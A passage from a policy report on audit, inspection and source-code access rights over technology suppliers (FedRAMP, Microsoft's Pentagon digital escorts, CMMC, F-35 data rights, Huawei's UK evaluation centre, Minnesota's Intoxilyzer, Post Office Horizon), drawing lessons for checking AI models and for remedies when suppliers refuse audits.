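For the higher classes, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) now requires assessors to examine the actual security measures, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. Assessors must also summarise any failures or disputes, and the provider must include that summary in its application without changing its meaning. If Coalfire and Kratos did have trouble getting information from Microsoft, an assessor in their position would now have to report it openly.

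However, the provider still arranges its own assessment. FedRAMP can assess a service itself, but describes this as "extremely rare". It relies on rules for assessors rather than changing who pays them. FedRAMP (2026) requires an accreditation body to check each assessment firm every year, and bars a firm from assessing a service within two years of advising on it. FedRAMP can withdraw its recognition from a firm that performs badly, and a firm that loses recognition twice can't get it back. These penalties give assessors a reason to stand up to a client only if FedRAMP notices when they give in.

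The rules settle less about diagrams. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires providers to explain how information flows through every part of the service, but prescribes neither a diagram nor a level of detail. An earlier draft of the rules had banned diagrams altogether. *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a guide from the assessment firm Schellman, notes that the rules no longer explicitly require even a boundary diagram, which shows what belongs to the service. A provider with a very complicated system could therefore still argue with reviewers about how much it must show. Providers must also list the encryption software they use in each service, but FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) makes government-validated software compulsory only for Class D.

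The 20x route could make deployment before review less common, because a provider can apply without an agency sponsor. FedRAMP can then assess a service before anyone in government depends on it. On the older route, a sponsoring agency still has to authorise the service before FedRAMP reviews it, as the Justice Department did with GCC High. The law firm Crowell, in *Time for a Change*, expects authorisations under the older standard to end by the end of 2028. Services that are already authorised do not have to follow most of the new rules until 2027.

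FedRAMP also has fewer people to check the evidence. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the programme had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million a year, its lowest in a decade. A 2024 White House memo had called for an expert programme that could validate providers' security claims. The GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves. Schellman also says that FedRAMP certifies that a standard assessment took place and leaves each agency to accept the risk. Many agencies lack the staff to review the evidence thoroughly themselves, so they will often rely on the assessor's work.

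By early November 2026, seven services had Class A certificates under 20x, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). The AI search company Perplexity had the first Class C certificate under the full new rules, and OpenAI's ChatGPT held one from the pilot. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process. These certificates cover the security of the service around a model, such as its logging and account management, rather than the model's behaviour. No service had reached Class D through 20x, so FedRAMP had not yet used the new process to certify a system as sensitive as GCC High.

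## Inspection rights in defence cloud and software contracts

The Pentagon is among the most powerful technology customers. It has its own auditors and investigators, and its standard cloud clause gives them access to a provider's facilities and staff. Yet in July 2025 its senior officials learned from journalists that engineers in China had been helping to maintain its cloud systems for almost a decade.

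### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident. Microsoft wanted the Pentagon's cloud business but had many of its engineers in India, China and Europe. According to ProPublica, the company told the government that hiring enough American engineers with security clearances would be very expensive. Microsoft settled on "digital escorts", Americans with clearances who would carry out the foreign engineers' instructions.

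An engineer in China who needed, for example, to update a firewall or read logs to trace a fault would briefly describe the job to an escort, who then copied the engineer's commands into the Pentagon's system. The engineer therefore never had direct access, as both Microsoft and the Pentagon's IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), later stressed. The data was the most sensitive kind of unclassified data, and some of it directly supported military operations.

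The arrangement depended on the escorts noticing if something was wrong, but many lacked the skills to do so. One job advert offered $18 to $28 an hour and listed most technical skills as "nice to have". An escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the idea, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. The staffing company that supplied escorts said it checked their technical skills and trained them.

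Microsoft must regularly give DISA a security plan for its cloud service. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan dated 28 February 2025, which described "escorted access" in a few paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. It said that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel". DISA accepted the plan, although it did not mention China or foreign engineers, or explain that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

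Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement in its security plans and the government approved it. The 2025 plan only partly supports this, because it mentioned the escorts but omitted the fact that would have alarmed a reader. Microsoft says its earlier plans used similar wording. When ProPublica first asked DISA about digital escorts, a spokesperson contacted more than three dozen people at the agency and found nobody who knew about them. Microsoft then told the reporter which document to check, and the reporter suggested that DISA search it for the word "escort". A few days later, DISA acknowledged that the programme existed.

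### The audit the Pentagon ordered

Three days after ProPublica published its story, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud. In late August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern and a third-party audit of the escort programme, at no cost to taxpayers, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. He said the audit would include code that Chinese nationals had submitted, MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon also opened its own investigation into whether any of the engineers had tampered with its systems.

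The letter was fairly mild. ProPublica pointed out that a "cure notice", which can lead to termination if the supplier does not fix the problem, would have been more serious. Hegseth said the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules", which would have made it harder to argue that Microsoft had broken its contract. If taxpayers weren't paying for the audit, Microsoft presumably was, so the auditor may have had the same conflict of interest as any assessor paid by the supplier.

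The Pentagon did not say who would carry out the audit. At the end of December 2025 it did not answer ProPublica's question about the status of the audit and the investigation, and later told ProPublica it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had completed the audit, and no published findings. The Pentagon may have good reasons to keep details of its cloud systems secret, but it could probably name the auditor and say whether the audit was finished without revealing a weakness.

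The audit would have been difficult in any case, because the auditors would have had to examine almost ten years of maintenance work. To judge whether a command was malicious, they would have needed to know what the engineer had been asked to fix. How much they could reconstruct would have depended on Microsoft's records.

The rules changed quickly. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned staff from adversarial countries from working on its cloud systems and required escorts to be technically qualified in the work they supervise. According to ProPublica, providers must also log each command and the identity and country of origin of the people involved. That December, Congress passed a law banning access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and requiring the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees by June 2026 and then annually for three years. The briefings cover security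 incidents and how well the controls work, so members of Congress may learn more than the public has.

### Why earlier checks missed the escorts

An auditor usually checks whether a supplier follows its security plan. If an auditor had picked 50 maintenance sessions at random and checked that a screened escort was present at each, Microsoft could have passed on all 50, because it was using escorts. The location of the person being escorted would not have affected the result.

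Microsoft says it demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos told ProPublica that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately", but it did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreign workers. If the assessors knew, they should arguably have said so in their reports, and if they didn't, they had watched the demonstration without finding out who was being escorted.

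The Pentagon's auditors could presumably have used their access right to interview the escorts. ProPublica had no such right, and reported the story using tips, a job advert, LinkedIn profiles, Microsoft's patents and interviews with people who had done the work. More access would not have helped the Pentagon much if nobody there thought to ask who was being escorted.

John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". But customers can't be expected to think of every question in advance. An auditor who followed one repair from the first request to the last command, and spoke to everyone involved, would have had a good chance of finding the engineers in China even without suspecting anything. This kind of audit takes longer than checking a sample against the plan and needs people who understand the technology.

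*Microsoft Omitted Key Details in DOD Security Filings on China-Related Program* (2025), a brief from the FDD, a Washington think tank focused on national security, proposed that the government approve a pool of independent auditors and stop suppliers from paying their own. It also proposed that security plans state the location, nationality and employer of everyone with access. This disclosure requirement would have dealt with the case more directly, since even a fully independent auditor might have tested only what the plan said. But it mostly guards against a repeat of the same problem, and the next omission may concern something else.

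It's also unclear whether Microsoft was unusual. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record when ProPublica asked whether they used escorts, and Oracle did not respond. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Pentagon for a list of all contractors that used Chinese personnel to maintain its systems (Cotton, 2025), which suggests that Congress did not have one.

### Contractors' scores for their own security

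The Pentagon has a similar problem with the computer networks of its other suppliers, which hold designs, plans and other sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors that handle this information must meet 110 security requirements, such as controlling who can log in and reporting incidents. A contractor scores 110 if it meets them all and loses one, three or five points for most of those it misses, so the score can be negative.

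Most contractors work out this score themselves. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns such scores "Low" confidence because they are self-generated. For a "Medium" assessment, government staff review the contractor's documents, and for a "High" one they also examine the systems and watch demonstrations. The contract clause behind these assessments gives the government access to the contractor's facilities, systems and personnel. The Pentagon has specialists to use this inspection right at the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the agency that manages the Pentagon's contracts.

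The government posts its own scores in the same database as the contractors' self-assessments (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The public can't see that database, so outsiders can't easily measure how much contractors overrate themselves. Other evidence suggests that many do, but it doesn't give a reliable rate.

In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, and tested the security controls at nine of them. It found that contractors did not consistently implement the security requirements in their contracts. The sample was not random, and nine companies are too few to estimate how many of the 12,075 had the same problems.

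Some contractors also doubt their own scores. In a 2026 survey for CyberSheath, which sells help with these requirements, self-assessed scores reached a record high, but only 65% of contractors were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. The fall may be partly good news, because a contractor that expects an outside assessor to check its score has a reason to judge it more critically.

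In a 2026 study reported by MeriTalk, only 63% of the contractors that had already been through a third-party assessment said they passed at the first attempt, even though nearly all had paid an outside firm to help them prepare. The firms that volunteered early were probably better prepared than the rest.

A contractor that knowingly reports a false score takes a legal risk. The Justice Department announced in 2021 that it would use the False Claims Act, which penalises companies for defrauding the government, against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity (ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (2026)). This probably deters deliberate lies better than overly optimistic scoring, because the government has to show that the contractor knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

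### The suspended certification scheme

The Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to replace many of these self-assessments with outside checks. It set up the programme in 2020, simplified it after contractors complained about the cost, and started putting its requirements into contracts on 10 November 2025. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels. The table's last column shows what the Pentagon could require while the programme was on hold, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*.

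| Level | Security requirements | Who was to assess the contractor | What contracts can require during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The contractor, every year | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related information, a third-party assessor, every three years | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | 134 | DIBCAC, every three years | No Level 3 certification |

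The second phase, which would have introduced the third-party assessments, was due on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. After six years of preparation, most contractors are again assessing their own compliance. Contractors must still affirm each year that they meet the requirements, and the Pentagon can still carry out what it calls "select government-led assessments".

Officials said their research suggested that the requirements would drive many businesses out of defence work (SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026)). Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers. In 2021, the Pentagon estimated that a single assessment could cost up to $117,768, depending on the type. A company with one small contract might reasonably decide that the work was no longer worthwhile.

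Assessors were also scarce. By December 2025, 92 firms were authorised to carry out the third-party assessments, for a supplier base of about 200,000 companies. Even if only one company in ten needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have had to complete about 72 a year. GAO found that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could grant waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

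An inspector general's audit in 2025 concluded that the Pentagon did not effectively follow its own procedures for checking that assessment firms were eligible before authorising them (Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026)). DIBCAC must assess each firm's security before the firm can start, and it is also the only body that can assess contractors at Level 3.

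The Pentagon asked contractors for their views and received over 1,100 responses, more than half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This support is unsurprising, since the contractors would have had to pay. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the programme should be more dynamic and rely less on checks at a single point in time. Her criticism is fair, but it applies equally to three-year certificates and three-year self-assessments.

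By late October the task force reviewing the programme had outlined some short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)), but the third-party requirement remained suspended. One cheaper option would be for DIBCAC to inspect a random sample of contractors each year. Most small companies would pay nothing in a given year, but all of them would have a reason to score themselves honestly, and the Pentagon could estimate how accurate the scores are.

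### Data rights in the F-35

The Pentagon owns its F-35 fighters but lacks some of the technical data it needs to maintain them, such as drawings, specifications and repair instructions. Under US defence purchasing rules, the government's rights to such data depend largely on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, it can use the data freely. If the costs were split, it can share the data for government purposes. If the company paid, the government usually can't give detailed design data to a competitor. Exceptions include broader rights to much of the data needed for routine operation and maintenance.

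The contract must also require the supplier to deliver the data in a usable form, because a right to use data does not include delivery. This adds to the price at a stage when the programme office is usually trying to keep it down. An office that leaves out the requirement may discover years later that it has rights to a drawing but no copy of it.

When the F-35 programme began in 2001, the Pentagon favoured giving the main contractor broad responsibility for a weapon throughout its life. Lockheed Martin would build the aircraft and manage much of its upkeep, so buying a full set of technical data seemed less necessary. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2014) recommended that the Pentagon work out which data rights it owned, which critical data it still needed and what that data would cost, which a buyer would ideally do before signing.

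Nine years later, the Pentagon still lacked technical data it needed. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) reported that the fleet could perform at least one of its missions only about 55% of the time in March 2023, and that more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. Missing technical data was only one cause, along with delays in opening repair depots, shortages of spare parts and inadequate training. Military mechanics who lack the instructions for a repair have to call in the contractor or send the part away, which makes it harder for the government to check whether the contractor's repair was necessary or fairly priced.

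The aircraft's logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), caused similar trouble. Lockheed Martin developed ALIS to track parts and maintenance and help determine whether an aircraft is fit to fly. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that ALIS sometimes marked an aircraft as unfit to fly because of missing or inaccurate records, even though the crew knew it was safe. The Pentagon decided to replace ALIS, but GAO found that officials had not settled how much of the system to keep or how to get access to the data they needed for the redesign.

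Congress has since told the military services to take over management of F-35 upkeep by October 2027. GAO recommended that they first decide which work the government should do itself, and then identify and obtain the data needed for it. That sequence makes sense, because a full set of data would be expensive and the services may never use much of it. But the Pentagon can't replace the fleet, and it now has to negotiate with the only company that can sell it much of that data.

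Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told reporters in 2023 that failing to secure these rights at the start had been a serious mistake. He said the Air Force would get the rights it needed for its next fighter while companies were still competing to build it.

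## Access to source code and system records

Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer turns into a working program. Suppliers usually treat it as a trade secret, so most customers never see it. But the UK government arranged for specialists to examine the code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and drivers in Minnesota went to court to see the code of the state's breath-test machine. The Post Office, which runs Britain's post offices, had a contractual right to records from its accounting system, Horizon, and used them to prosecute people who ran its branches. These cases are the closest precedents for examining an AI model because the outsiders needed evidence about the system itself.

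### Huawei's evaluation centre

Huawei supplies equipment for Britain's phone and broadband networks, and the government saw this as a possible security risk. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to look for weaknesses in the equipment. The centre's access came from an agreement between Huawei and the government, not from an audit clause in the network operators' contracts. Huawei presumably accepted the agreement so that it could keep selling to the operators.

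Huawei owned and paid for the centre and employed its staff, which looks like a conflict of interest. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee recommended that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, employ the staff instead. The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, rejected this in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei's employees could see all the products and code and talk to the engineers, whereas the company's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for outsiders. Darroch also thought taxpayers might become liable if GCHQ put itself between Huawei and its customers.

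The government took more control over the staff instead. GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers, and permanent staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Clearance typically took six months, and the centre escorted new recruits until they had it. In 2018 one recruit failed clearance and had to leave.

An Oversight Board began work in 2014, with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Its other members came from government departments, the centre and network operators such as BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision if members disagreed. The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year. The auditors had no major concerns in 2018, but they did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work.

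By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff and a new building, which Huawei's headquarters had approved to hold all the company's source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that the centre evaluated 39 products that year and examined how three operators had combined Huawei products in their networks. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least every two years.

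Huawei had 30 days to deliver source code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware, and the auditors found that it sometimes missed these deadlines. In 2020 it delivered hardware late for six of nine requests, though the board was satisfied that the delays did not affect the centre's work.

The most revealing check may have taken place in Shanghai in June 2018. Huawei presented its process for managing software components, with some evidence that its engineers followed it. Officials from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, then chose a component themselves, the encryption library OpenSSL, and had specific queries run on Huawei's live development database. They found that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities. An auditor who saw only the presentation could have missed this.

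The centre found similar problems in the software for a 4G base station. One version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases. A later version had six, but it still appeared to include code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. Huawei had told its programmers to avoid certain functions that can corrupt a computer's memory, but the centre found code that gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than fixing it.

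### Matching the code to the running software

Source code is good evidence about a system only if it is the code the system runs. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of instructions a machine executes. The centre tried to build a binary from its own copy of the code and compare it with the one Huawei had released. The two did not have to be identical, but the centre had to be able to explain any differences.

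In 2018 the centre was still trying to produce repeatable builds of four pilot products. It had succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no UK operator could use that version because it depended on other software that did not fit their networks.

The main obstacle was the way Huawei built its software. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools could produce different binaries from the same code. Components with the same version number could also differ significantly. The NCSC's predecessor first demanded better management of code and build tools in 2010. When the centre described many of these problems in a 2016 report, Huawei rejected its findings. The board concluded in 2019 that nobody could be confident that British networks were running the code the centre had examined.

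The board reported only that the NCSC did not believe the defects it had found were the result of Chinese state interference, but Huawei (2019) claimed that the report had confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. As long as the centre could not match the code to the binaries, reading the code could not rule out a backdoor in the running software. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the centre had the right code, which could still be insecure.

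Huawei made progress in 2020, ten years after the centre opened. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), it supplied code that the centre could link to the released software for eight product builds that year, and committed to doing so from that December for all official releases of network products sold in the UK.

### What the findings changed

The centre's work led to many specific repairs. Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre found and reported in 2020. It was also replacing an old operating system that its manufacturer no longer routinely supported. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019, and they dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% for 2021.

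Changing how Huawei wrote software was harder. The company promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the oversight board said in 2019 that this was only a proposed budget for unspecified activities. The board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020, and for years it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

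In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. This was the strongest sanction, but the board's findings did not directly lead to it. New US trade restrictions had affected Huawei's supply of components, and the NCSC was concerned that it and the centre would no longer be able to provide enough assurance about some products. The board had no input into the government's decisions that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). It also had no power over what operators bought, though its earlier findings may have made Huawei harder to defend.

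The board published its analysis in full, with no confidential annex, but continued publication depended on the government. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. No annual report had come out since 2021, although the centre was still operating.

### Minnesota's breath-test machine

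Police in Minnesota used the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, made by the company CMI, to measure the alcohol in drivers' breath. The state asked for bids in 1996 and awarded CMI the contract in January 1997. The contract gave the state the copyright in any material CMI created while performing it. Special Condition 12 required CMI, when a court ordered it, to provide "information" to lawyers for people charged on the basis of a breath test. The condition did not define "information", and the two sides later disagreed about whether it included the device's source code.

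In 2006 a driver named Dale Underdahl asked for the breath tester's source code, arguing that he needed it to check whether his test result was reliable. A county court ordered the state to produce it. In 2007 the Minnesota Supreme Court refused the state's request to block the order, because the state had admitted that it owned some of the code and the copyright clause supported this. The blog post *Minnesota Court Orders Release of Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2007) welcomed the decision but warned that it might not set a broad precedent, since it depended on that clause.

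The state owned part of the code, but its forensic laboratory swore that it had never had the code and that only CMI did, according to the Minnesota Court of Appeals (2009). The Pentagon can face the same problem with technical drawings.

In a court filing, CMI of Kentucky argued that its bid had defined "information" as the machine's operation manual, that the state had accepted this definition, and that its duty had expired with the contract in January 2008. It also argued that Special Condition 12 covered only criminal cases, which would have excluded drivers in civil proceedings over their licences. CMI called the code a trade secret but denied that it was refusing all access. CMI of Kentucky's *Answer and Counterclaim for Declaratory Judgment* said that the company had offered the code since about September 2007 to anyone with a valid court order, if they signed a non-disclosure agreement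 and the court issued a protective order. It also wanted them to cover its costs.

The state sued CMI in federal court in 2008. But the state was also prosecuting the people who wanted the code, and it had previously argued that the code was irrelevant to their cases. The judge let four of them join the lawsuit because the state could not adequately represent them. Customers who negotiate access for outsiders may often have a similar conflict of interest, especially if the outsiders could find a fault that embarrasses the customer too.

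The Minnesota Supreme Court's *State of Minnesota vs. Dale Lee Underdahl* (2009) required criminal defendants seeking the source code to submit evidence that it might help their defence, though the threshold was low. Underdahl lost this time because he had submitted none. Another driver, Timothy Brunner, won with written testimony from a computer scientist about voting machines and a report on defects in New Jersey's breath tester. The court again held that the state had possession or control of the code. Courts eventually granted requests for it in more than 4,200 cases, and prosecutors dropped some cases because they could not produce it.

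### Seeing the Intoxilyzer's code

The state and CMI proposed a settlement, but the federal judge rejected it. He thought it was unreasonable to make Minnesota defendants, some of whom could not afford a lawyer, travel to Kentucky. He also noted a dispute over whether the format allowed proper analysis.

The second settlement still required defendants and their lawyers to go to CMI's headquarters in Kentucky to see the full code, though they could see a bound paper copy in Minnesota, MPR News' *Breathalyzer maker agrees to give state access to code* (2009) reported. The lawyers for the four defendants objected in *Plaintiffs-Intervenors' Objection and Memorandum in Opposition to Proposed Consent Judgment* (Ramsay, Koewler and Gores, 2009), comparing analysing code on paper to testing a gun from a photograph. The electronic copy would be available only from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., though some automated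 analyses take longer than eight hours. It would also include only the current version of the code, so an expert could not check earlier versions that had run on the same machine. The lawyers pointed out that experts in the New Jersey case had examined the code in their own laboratories.

CMI agreed to pay the state $50,000 for experts to analyse and defend the code, but the defendants had to pay for their own experts. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota approved the settlement in July 2009 (*Minnesota, State of v. CMI of Kentucky, Inc*, 2009).

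One of the defendants' experts, Timothy Black, went to Kentucky that August and spent six and a half hours on the code, including time to plan and review his notes. The code ran to more than 1,113 printed pages, so reading all of it in that time would have meant spending about 21 seconds on each page. Black concentrated on a few areas he thought were likely to cause trouble. He also ran experiments on the machine, but the trial judge later criticised him for documenting them poorly.

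A single judge heard the challenges together over about two weeks in December 2010. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In Re* (2012), the defendants' main expert firm, Computer Forensic Services, did a thorough analysis and concluded that the machines gave valid measurements and worked as designed. The state then called the firm's vice president as its own witness.

Karl Schubert, who had read the code line by line for the firm, testified for the defendants that a reading of 0.08, the legal limit, was accurate only to within 10%. On that estimate, the true value could be anywhere from 0.072 to 0.088. He wanted the machine to report this margin, but the judge considered that a policy question unrelated to faults in the code.

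The defendants did prove one fault. The machine needed at least 1.1 litres of breath, but one version of the software raised this to about 1.8 litres if a person blew very hard. The machine could therefore reject an adequate breath as a "deficient sample", and the police could charge the driver with refusing the test. The judge ruled that prosecutors could not use a deficient-sample result from that version without other evidence that the driver was responsible. However, he found the machine's numerical readings reliable and barred defendants from using the alleged code defects to challenge them in their own trials. In June 2012, six years after Underdahl first asked for the code, the Supreme Court upheld these rulings, with three justices dissenting.

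It is unclear whether access to the code did much to prove the fault. The state's laboratory had corresponded with CMI about breath problems since 2006 and had reproduced the fault by testing the machine. This somewhat supports CMI's argument that reading source code isn't the usual way to check a measuring instrument. But defendants could not easily run as many tests as the laboratory, and the line-by-line review gave the court good reason to trust the numerical readings.

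### Horizon's audit records

The Post Office began introducing Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon recorded sales and calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data, most of them in cases brought by the Post Office.

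Fujitsu kept an archive of branch transactions, and the Post Office could ask for extracts through what the contract called audit record queries. For much of the period, the Post Office was allowed 720 queries a year and had to pay for any more. It had more than 11,000 branches, so the allowance covered less than one query a year for every 15 branches.

The allowance gave the Post Office a reason to ration its requests for data. It prosecuted some people without getting the data, and in other cases it obtained data for only part of the period covered by the charges. Accused sub-postmasters had the greatest need for the evidence, but they had no contract with Fujitsu and could not order the records directly, so they depended on the Post Office to obtain them.

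Even when the records arrived, they were incomplete. Fujitsu extracted the data and put only some of the fields into a spreadsheet. In 2013 Helen Rose, a Post Office security analyst, examined a disputed payment at a branch in Lepton, West Yorkshire. Horizon had automatically reversed the payment after a communications failure, but the standard data did not make this clear, so an investigator could have attributed the reversal to the sub-postmaster. Fujitsu had also discovered in 2010 that some extracts contained duplicate transactions that were not marked as duplicates.

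The transaction records could not replace Fujitsu's records of faults, including its Known Error Log, which described problems its support staff had encountered. Sub-postmasters obtained the log only when they sued the Post Office as a group. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause, and had caused, false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, partly because the Post Office had failed to disclose evidence about Horizon's reliability. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

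The first volume of the public inquiry's report on the scandal, published in July 2025, covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that senior Post Office staff knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, but that the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. Better audit rights alone would probably not have prevented the prosecutions, because the Post Office had little interest in using them to discredit its own evidence.

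### How the access compared

| | Huawei | Intoxilyzer | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could examine | Source code, equipment and, on visits, live development systems | Source code and working machines | Extracts from transaction records |
| Time | Year-round, from 2010 | Office hours at CMI; one expert spent 6.5 hours | One query at a time, with a yearly allowance |
| Place | Huawei's secure building in England | CMI's offices in Kentucky, or a paper copy in Minnesota | Fujitsu extracted the data and sent it out |
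| Who examined it | About 40 vetted specialists employed by Huawei | Experts hired by each side | Post Office investigators, often relying on Fujitsu's explanations |
| Publication | Annual reports, until 2021 | Findings aired in court | Mostly through litigation and the inquiry |
| Match with the running system | Eight builds matched in 2020 | Electronic copy limited to the current version | Standard extracts could hide the system's own actions |

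The Huawei centre had by far the deepest access, and its staff had years to learn how the company's software worked. This arrangement is expensive and probably required a government that could threaten Huawei's access to a national market. An ordinary customer is more likely to get something like the Intoxilyzer terms, under which its examiner would have a few days at the supplier's offices and could not use their own tools.

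The centre's independence is more surprising, since Huawei paid its staff. They still reported hundreds of problems, whereas the assessors Microsoft paid allegedly shared their doubts about its government cloud only in private. The difference is probably due in part to GCHQ's role in hiring the staff and to a board that published the results. But Huawei's position still gave it some influence. In 2020 a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine, and the board responded that no contract or negotiation should unduly constrain that choice.

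Working at the supplier's premises is not necessarily a serious restriction. The Huawei centre could keep copies of the code, set up replicas of operators' networks and develop its own tools over several years. The defendants' experts in Minnesota had to travel to CMI whenever they wanted to use the electronic code, which made it harder to follow up on anything they noticed. For a complex system, being able to return with new questions may be more useful than a longer first visit.

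An evaluator of an AI model would also have to check that the lab was running the model it had provided for examination. This could be easier than matching Huawei's code, because a lab could compute a digital fingerprint of the file containing the model's weights, and any change to the file would change the fingerprint. But the fingerprint would not cover the instructions, filters and other software that the lab puts around the model, which also affect its behaviour. The evaluator would also need a way to confirm that the lab's servers had loaded the file with that fingerprint, and to repeat the check whenever the lab updated the model.

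## What happens when a supplier refuses

Suppliers rarely refuse an audit outright. FedRAMP spent years asking Microsoft to explain where GCC High encrypted its data. Microsoft never openly refused, but it did not provide diagrams that satisfied the reviewers. A customer in that position can escalate the request, withhold payment, claim damages, ask a court to order access, or terminate the contract.

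Escalation means taking the request to more senior people, and sometimes to a mediator. It is cheap and probably resolves most disputes, because the supplier's managers want the contract renewed and can overrule staff who are slow to find the evidence. But it gives a reluctant supplier more time to delay, and it works only if the supplier wants to avoid the next step.

### Withheld payment

A customer can stop payment quickly and without going to court. This gave the Ministry of Justice a strong position against G4S and Serco, but by then the ministry had evidence of overbilling. A customer whose supplier has refused an audit usually can't identify an overpayment to deduct, because the audit was supposed to find it. Unless the contract lets the customer withhold payment for the refusal itself, doing so may put the customer in breach.

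The supplier may also be able to retaliate. According to a judgment published by The National Archives, the software company R&R claimed that its customer Blade owed it more than £40,000, which Blade disputed. In August 2017, R&R remotely locked the software, and Blade could no longer read its own data. Blade went to court in February 2018 to regain access. A customer that runs its business on the supplier's system would have to consider this risk before it stopped paying.

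A contract can make withholding payment safer by setting the deduction in advance. Outsourcing contracts often contain "service credits", which reduce the monthly fee when the supplier misses a target. A customer could negotiate a credit for each week that audit evidence is late.

### Why damages are hard to prove

Damages compensate a customer for a loss, and a refused audit causes no obvious loss. A customer that suspects overbilling has to prove it, and the supplier holds the records. Suing over the bills may work better, since a court can then order the supplier to disclose documents, but the customer first needs enough evidence to bring that claim.

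Loss from a refused security audit is even harder to prove. Suppose a supplier refuses an audit and an attack later costs the customer £5 million. The customer would have to show that the audit would have found the weakness and that the supplier would then have fixed it in time. If the first had a 70% chance and the second 65%, the chance of both was about 46%. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so the customer could lose even though each step was likely. A court may draw conclusions against a supplier that withheld evidence, which helps the customer somewhat. Even if the customer wins, the contract may cap what the supplier has to pay.

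The parties can avoid the need to prove loss by agreeing on a fixed sum that the supplier must pay for each day it refuses an audit. English courts will generally enforce such a term unless the sum is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in the audit.

### Court orders for access

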